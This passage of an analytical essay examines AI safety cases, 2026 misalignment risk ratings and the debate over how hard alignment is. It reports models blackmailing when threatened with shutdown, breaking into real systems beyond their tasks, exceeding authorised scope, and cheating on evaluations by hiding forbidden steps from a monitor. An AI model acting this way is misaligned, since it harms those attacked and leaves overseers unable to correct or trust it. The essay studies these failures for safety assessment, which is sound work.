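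British industry did much to develop safety cases. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit a safety case to the regulator, and the law has required this since 1992. The operator has to argue that its particular platform is safe, not just show that it follows a general list of rules.

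In the invoice company's safety case, the claim is the $50,000 limit on yearly losses, and the evidence is the guard's proof, the attack trials and the telephone check on new bank details. The argument connecting them is that payments are capped at $5,000, so losing $50,000 in a year would take at least ten wrong payments, which is very unlikely given the evidence.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Company records may show that 12 payments went astray last year, which would count directly against the claim. The testers may have left some successful attacks out of their results, which would make the evidence unreliable. Or the staff may be calling the number printed on the forged letter, so the evidence that they telephone would be true but wouldn't support the conclusion. The company must answer each defeater, narrow its claim or admit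 that the doubt remains.

Critics object that people often write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

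An AI company has a similar temptation, because it earns money from the model whose safety it is assessing. The best protection is to have people who can see the evidence and gain nothing from the launch look for reasons the safety case could be wrong. Without such a search, a longer safety case may only make a weak argument harder to find.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes the most detailed arguments of this sort. In April 2026 Anthropic put the risk from misalignment at very low, though higher than for earlier models. It relied on several layers, including monitoring during training, alignment assessments, monitoring of internal use and security controls. Its later ratings changed as follows:

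| Date | Models | Rated risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low | Not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had this rating, and no new worrying properties |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | More uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | The assessment in the August Risk Report still holds |

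The July rating in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 depends on the earlier rating for Fable 5, so a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. The card also reports that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, or fewer than 100 per million, involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. This figure includes only the attempts that the monitoring caught. Anthropic says they were aimed at completing the user's task.

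Six days after the card appeared, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the rating's change from "very low" to "low" to increased uncertainty after these disclosures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its estimate publicly. But the break-ins had happened before the July card came out, so the model's users had relied on a rating that left out important evidence.

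Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the full argument, which bases the rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without detection. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

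Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence divides the odds by five. The chance falls to about one in 5,600. Now suppose all four lines assume that the models can't hide much, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case the evidence would leave the chance at 10 per cent. The overall chance is then about one in 190. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than it believes.

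Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. According to the Russian report, Mythos 5 wrote that the assessment was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. People can check such criticisms, but praise from a misaligned model would be very weak evidence that the assessment is sound.

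Outside reviewers have had varying access. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

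Readers can't fully check this conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. METR's agreement is a good reason to trust Anthropic's rating more than if Anthropic alone had vouched for it, but outsiders still can't look for defeaters in evidence they haven't seen.

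"Low" is a considered judgement about particular models at a particular time. It is not an upper limit on a probability, so no one can compare it with the limits for aircraft or reactors, or use it to calculate how releasing ten more Anthropic models would change the risk. Anthropic doesn't present it as a guarantee. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) quotes a post in which the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's public benefit report (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety among the goals by which the company measures its progress.

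### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before the training runs that produce the most capable new models. Anthropic publishes its system cards when a model is finished. OpenAI's timing makes sense because an agent can do damage during training, as the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's own agents showed.

But the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It would have to rely on forecasts from weaker models and on evidence that its training environment is secure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. Engineers can test such controls before training starts. The forecast is much harder to support, especially if the model's abilities jump suddenly, and such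 a jump could weaken several controls at once.

A rule requiring a safety case first is further from a quantitative guarantee than Anthropic's ratings are, because it sets when a developer must make its argument and isn't a claim that any model is safe. Someone still has to decide how low the argument must show the risk to be, and who may reject the argument.

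## Is step-by-step alignment research closing the gap?

A safety case can only draw on what developers know about aligning models, and they learn a little more with each generation. Whether they will learn enough in time depends on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible.

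### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Engineers made steam engines safe by building them, watching them fail and improving the design. The Apollo programme took an enormous, carefully organised effort. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and mathematicians have failed to answer it since 1971.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands the scale, explains that researchers don't need to know where alignment falls on it. Each advance covers harder cases than before and so makes a good outcome more likely, as each unit of work towards an unknown threshold does in the climate comparison.

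The amount of work done so far doesn't show where alignment falls on the difficulty scale. One rough estimate, made with the help of chatbots, puts work on steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, all rocketry up to the end of Apollo at about 3.5 million, and AI safety at 3,600 to 27,000. P versus NP, the hardest of these problems, has had about the least work, at 3,000 to 6,000 person-years.

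Tracking whether repairs still work as models become more capable would be more informative. If developers can spot and correct each new failure, and the corrections still work in the next generation, alignment looks about as hard as building the steam engine. If corrections last only when many teams test every part and plan for failures that haven't happened yet, it looks about as hard as the Apollo program. Proof that whole families of methods can't work would be evidence for the hard end of the scale. Mathematicians have such proofs for three lines of attack on P versus NP. The closest result in alignment may be the theorem about undetectable backdoors, but its strongest form covers only one simple type of network.

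Success at one of the easier marks would still not amount to a guarantee. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and three astronauts died in a fire on the ground. A one-in-seven chance of failure is about 14 million times Russell's more lenient limit on extinction risk.

### What Hubinger thinks nobody has tested

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) writes that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what an average person would. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. But he thinks they have little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo program, because they have not yet met the problems that made researchers expect alignment to be hard.

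One of these problems is supervising work that people can't judge. For now, people can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was wrong, although they may need another model's help if the record is long.

Another question is whether good behaviour carries over to situations that people can't check. In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways this could go badly wrong and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic.

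| Threat | Probability in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning favours a misaligned persona, or character, that the model can adopt | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Has hardly been tested |

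If the three threats are independent, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges give a 37 per cent chance that at least one is catastrophic. The best news so far concerns the first threat, which contributed least to that total, so lowering its probability to 3 per cent reduces the total only to 34 per cent.

Hubinger expects misaligned personas to become harder to detect. A weak model that tries to imitate a scheming superintelligence does it badly, so training discourages the attempt, but a more capable model might do it well enough to be rewarded. Garriga-Alonso replies that the training text contains no real superintelligences to imitate, so a model would need a lot of further training to produce one.

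The third threat comes from the tasks companies want done. Training an agent to run a business for profit rewards it for gaining money and influence. If long training on such tasks gives the agent lasting goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes them. Garriga-Alonso accepts that this holds for most mathematically possible agents, but developers start with models trained on human writing, and he expects a model taught to accept correction to keep accepting it. Hubinger answers that this won't help if only agents that seek power can earn high rewards.

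The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests bear on both threats. The models worked on these exercises for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done, so the third threat did not appear. But detection was harder than Hubinger had described. One of the monitors Anthropic later tried on the record missed the incident because Claude Mythos 5 had written so persuasively that it was in a simulation.

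Leike expects safeguards to evolve with the models, but his remark about "easy mode" is close to Hubinger's view. He told Transformer, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

### A steam car without brakes

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens doubts that people would survive even if alignment falls at the easy end of the scale. He notes that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and is said to have driven into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine a designer who dies if the first vehicle has any such fault. An AI company could likewise solve every problem its weaker models have and still miss one that only a superintelligence has.

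One reader objected that a pump and a vehicle are different machines, whereas a superintelligence built with current methods would be a larger version of models that developers had already studied. That makes a problem like the missing brake less likely but still possible, because a larger model can have opportunities that no smaller one had. In what he calls an off-the-cuff estimate, Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10 per cent even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

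He also doubts that companies are working as if the problem were hard. Dickens (2026) writes in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* that AI capabilities receive more than 100 times as much investment as safety. Cryptographers, by contrast, spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. He guesses that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would have an 80 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

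Dickens acknowledges that he made many strong claims with little justification. Careless conduct also doesn't show that alignment is hard, though it lowers the chance of success at any given level of difficulty. Greenblatt, who is less pessimistic, agrees that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

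Both were impressed by how much models learn about human values from text. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could understand such values. At the time, the most impressive systems learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Today's models learn what people mean by "helpful" and "harmful" before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. This removes one obstacle, but a model can understand a value without acting on it.

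Garriga-Alonso therefore looks at behaviour. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader bought shares on an illegal tip while its colleagues pressed it for results. He thinks it was doing what it inferred its managers wanted. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, the model almost never did it. He also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent.

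If Garriga-Alonso is right, models should stop once they understand that nobody wants the harm. The 2026 break-ins partly test this. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, as he would predict. Mythos 5 fits his account less well, because it kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

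Garriga-Alonso also argues that models write down their reasoning honestly, so people would have seen any plan to take over. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but separate copies shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This weakens the claim that written reasoning is reliable, though nothing in the incident suggests a plan to take over.

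His remaining argument is that progress has been gradual, so each aligned model can help supervise a successor that is only slightly more capable. Hubinger replied that the gap between generations is growing. Another participant in their debate pointed out that scores on common measures of ability have risen in roughly equal steps, and nobody has shown which measure best predicts how hard supervision will be.

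Dalrymple's reasons are harder to assess. Vals's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* includes a dialogue in which Dalrymple says that current models are "in the right basin", meaning that they would more likely than not end up good if they improved themselves by reflecting on their values. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, which learned to win without any grounding in human culture. He still considers a risk of 5 to 8 per cent unacceptable.

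Part of his evidence comes from his own conversations with models, and he lists it as non-transferable. He and Vals postponed their discussion of the rest. According to the AI-written summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his estimate later fell below 5 per cent, and he warned listeners against changing their own views because of his conviction. The summary also reports that he thought Claude Fable 5 was "back on track" after two disappointing models. Anthropic's tests found the most reckless behaviour in Mythos 5, which shares a system card with Fable 5.

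Dalrymple's estimate is also only for extinction, not loss of control. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of the far future, so he could welcome an outcome that others would call a failure of alignment.

The good behaviour of current models is less reassuring the more likely it would have been even if alignment were hard. Suppose a person thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and expects models like today's to behave well with 90 per cent probability if it is easy. If they expect good behaviour with 60 per cent probability if alignment is hard, seeing it raises their probability that alignment is easy from 50 to 60 per cent. If they expect it with only 10 per cent probability in the hard case, seeing it raises that probability to 90 per cent.

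Garriga-Alonso favours something like the lower figure, because the older theory led him to expect models to pursue goals ruthlessly by now. Hubinger favours the higher one. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* supports Hubinger, since its author basically trusts current models but says most of this trust comes from their inability to seize power. That trust should shrink as models become more capable.

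### Rates of misbehaviour

Measurements could settle some of this, but developers change their tests along with their models. The table lists only results from the same test.

| Behaviour | Earlier result | Later result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail when threatened with shutdown | Claude Opus 4: up to 96% | Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5: 0% | Anthropic's own test, with a limited set of scenarios |
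| Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule | OpenAI's o3: 13% | o3 after special training: 0.4% | The model may have recognised some tests |
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% | The models said they were in a simulation, and they were |
| Unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra before release: 29.2% | Some safeguards were switched off |

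The first three rates fell, although the second comparison is between two versions of one model. The fourth rose more than fourfold. Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing a task. Biased reasoning has generally declined since the Claude 4 models, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this and related behaviour. Anthropic found no single cause, and until it can explain the exception, it can't rely on the trend to predict how the next model will behave.

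All the rates above zero are far from meeting the standards of other industries. Thirty per cent is 30 million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million, and 0.4 per cent is 400,000 times the limit. The fall from 80 to 30 per cent reduced the rate by a factor of 2.7, and it would take about 18 more reductions of that size to get from 30 per cent to the limit.

Comparing a model with an aircraft requires a rate per hour. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of taking a severely harmful action in a 20-hour run, its hourly rate is about 1.8 per cent, which is about 18 million times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

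But these units don't match. Testers choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, whereas an airliner's limit covers ordinary flights. A harmful action is also not a crash, let alone an extinction. To compare the test results with Russell's yearly limit, a regulator would need something like

yearly risk ≈ *N* × *f* × *c*

where *N* is the number of tempting situations in a year, *f* is the chance that the model misbehaves in one of them, and *c* is the chance that its misbehaviour causes a catastrophe. With 1,000 such situations and an *f* of 30 per cent, *c* could be at most one in 30 billion.

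The tests measure only *f*. For now *c* is probably tiny, because the models can't overpower people, but it will grow as they become more capable. If *f* falls from 80 to 30 per cent while *c* grows tenfold, the risk nearly quadruples.

The choice of denominator can also change a rate greatly. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. Anthropic found six of them by searching about 141,000 records in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 23,500. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of those records showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so most of the others probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. Counting all 481 million gives a rate of one in 69 million for the seven runs, which looks close to Russell's limit.

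### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers hope AI will speed up alignment research. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan", as long as people also keep working on the hard problems. Dickens calls it "horrifyingly bad", because companies would rely on an unknown method of unknown reliability.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) applied the idea to scalable oversight. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested it more broadly by having agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten failures in small models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

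Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another model checked its code for violations. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

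For each of three to five benchmarks (standard tests), they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *k* values and takes the *k*th root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

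Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents needed only a small improvement to win.

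In its most striking comparison, for deception, Anthropic reports 85 per cent for Claude and an average of 20 per cent for six human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, so the best researcher must have come much closer to Claude than the average suggests. Chen and colleagues themselves don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

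In another experiment, more relevant to supervision in stages, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on these ten measures, but not that it would detect a problem outside them.

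A monitor also found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those 39 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance, and others hid forbidden steps from the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

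If the score measures how often a model avoids a failure, the best result, which closes 96 per cent of the gap, makes failures 25 times rarer, and closing 26 per cent removes only about a quarter of them. These improvements are useful but small compared with a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

They also require a benchmark, and people can build one only for a failure they already know about. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. It also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. It now has such a test, and an automated researcher could work on it, but only because people survived the first failure and noticed it.

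A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of recorded failures whose kind has appeared only once. If a company has recorded 1,000 failures and 20 of them are of kinds seen only once, the next failure has about a 2% chance of being of a new kind. But the method assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, which is no longer true when a more capable model replaces the old one.

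### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after finding in internal tests that the model strayed outside its authorised scope. The tests caught the problem before customers had the model, and OpenAI accepted a delay. The company's November proposal on capability thresholds would make such restraint a general rule.

But OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the Hugging Face break-in about two months earlier, and its next model still exceeded its authority. Automated researchers can show large gains on small models while a leading company struggles with a similar failure in a large one, because it is easier to raise a clear benchmark score than to keep an agent within scope on every task it might receive.

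Such decisions also affect how people should read published trends. If companies withhold the models that fail, the released models will look better than the full set of trained models. A developer may also adjust a model until it passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If the developer tries ten such versions, and their results are independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one passes.

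### Better averages and rarer disasters

Better average behaviour doesn't necessarily make the worst actions rarer. Suppose an old model breaks a rule in one task in 100, and one in 10,000 of these breaches is severe. A severe breach then happens once in a million tasks. A new model breaks a rule in only one task in 1,000, but it is so much more capable that one in 100 of its breaches is severe. Severe breaches now happen once in 100,000 tasks, ten times as often as before.

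The 2026 evidence allows for this possibility. Average behaviour improved on several tests, but Anthropic describes the break-ins as more severe than anything it had reported in earlier system cards. Seven runs are too few to show whether severe actions are becoming more common, and few people looked for them in earlier models.

Even if severe actions became rarer among current models, developers would have to know why before they could expect the same of superhuman systems, whose work they can't judge. Hubinger wants researchers to get much better at predicting a model's behaviour from its training. They can practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned, where they can check their predictions.

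The record so far is short and mixed. In early 2023 Hubinger and his colleagues argued that training a model only to predict text would not turn it into an agent with goals of its own, and this has held up as models have grown. But Anthropic's pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. A long run of correct predictions about increasingly capable models would be the best reason yet for confidence in the next prediction. By the formula for a company's safety record, even 50 correct predictions in a row would leave about a 2 per cent chance that the next is wrong.
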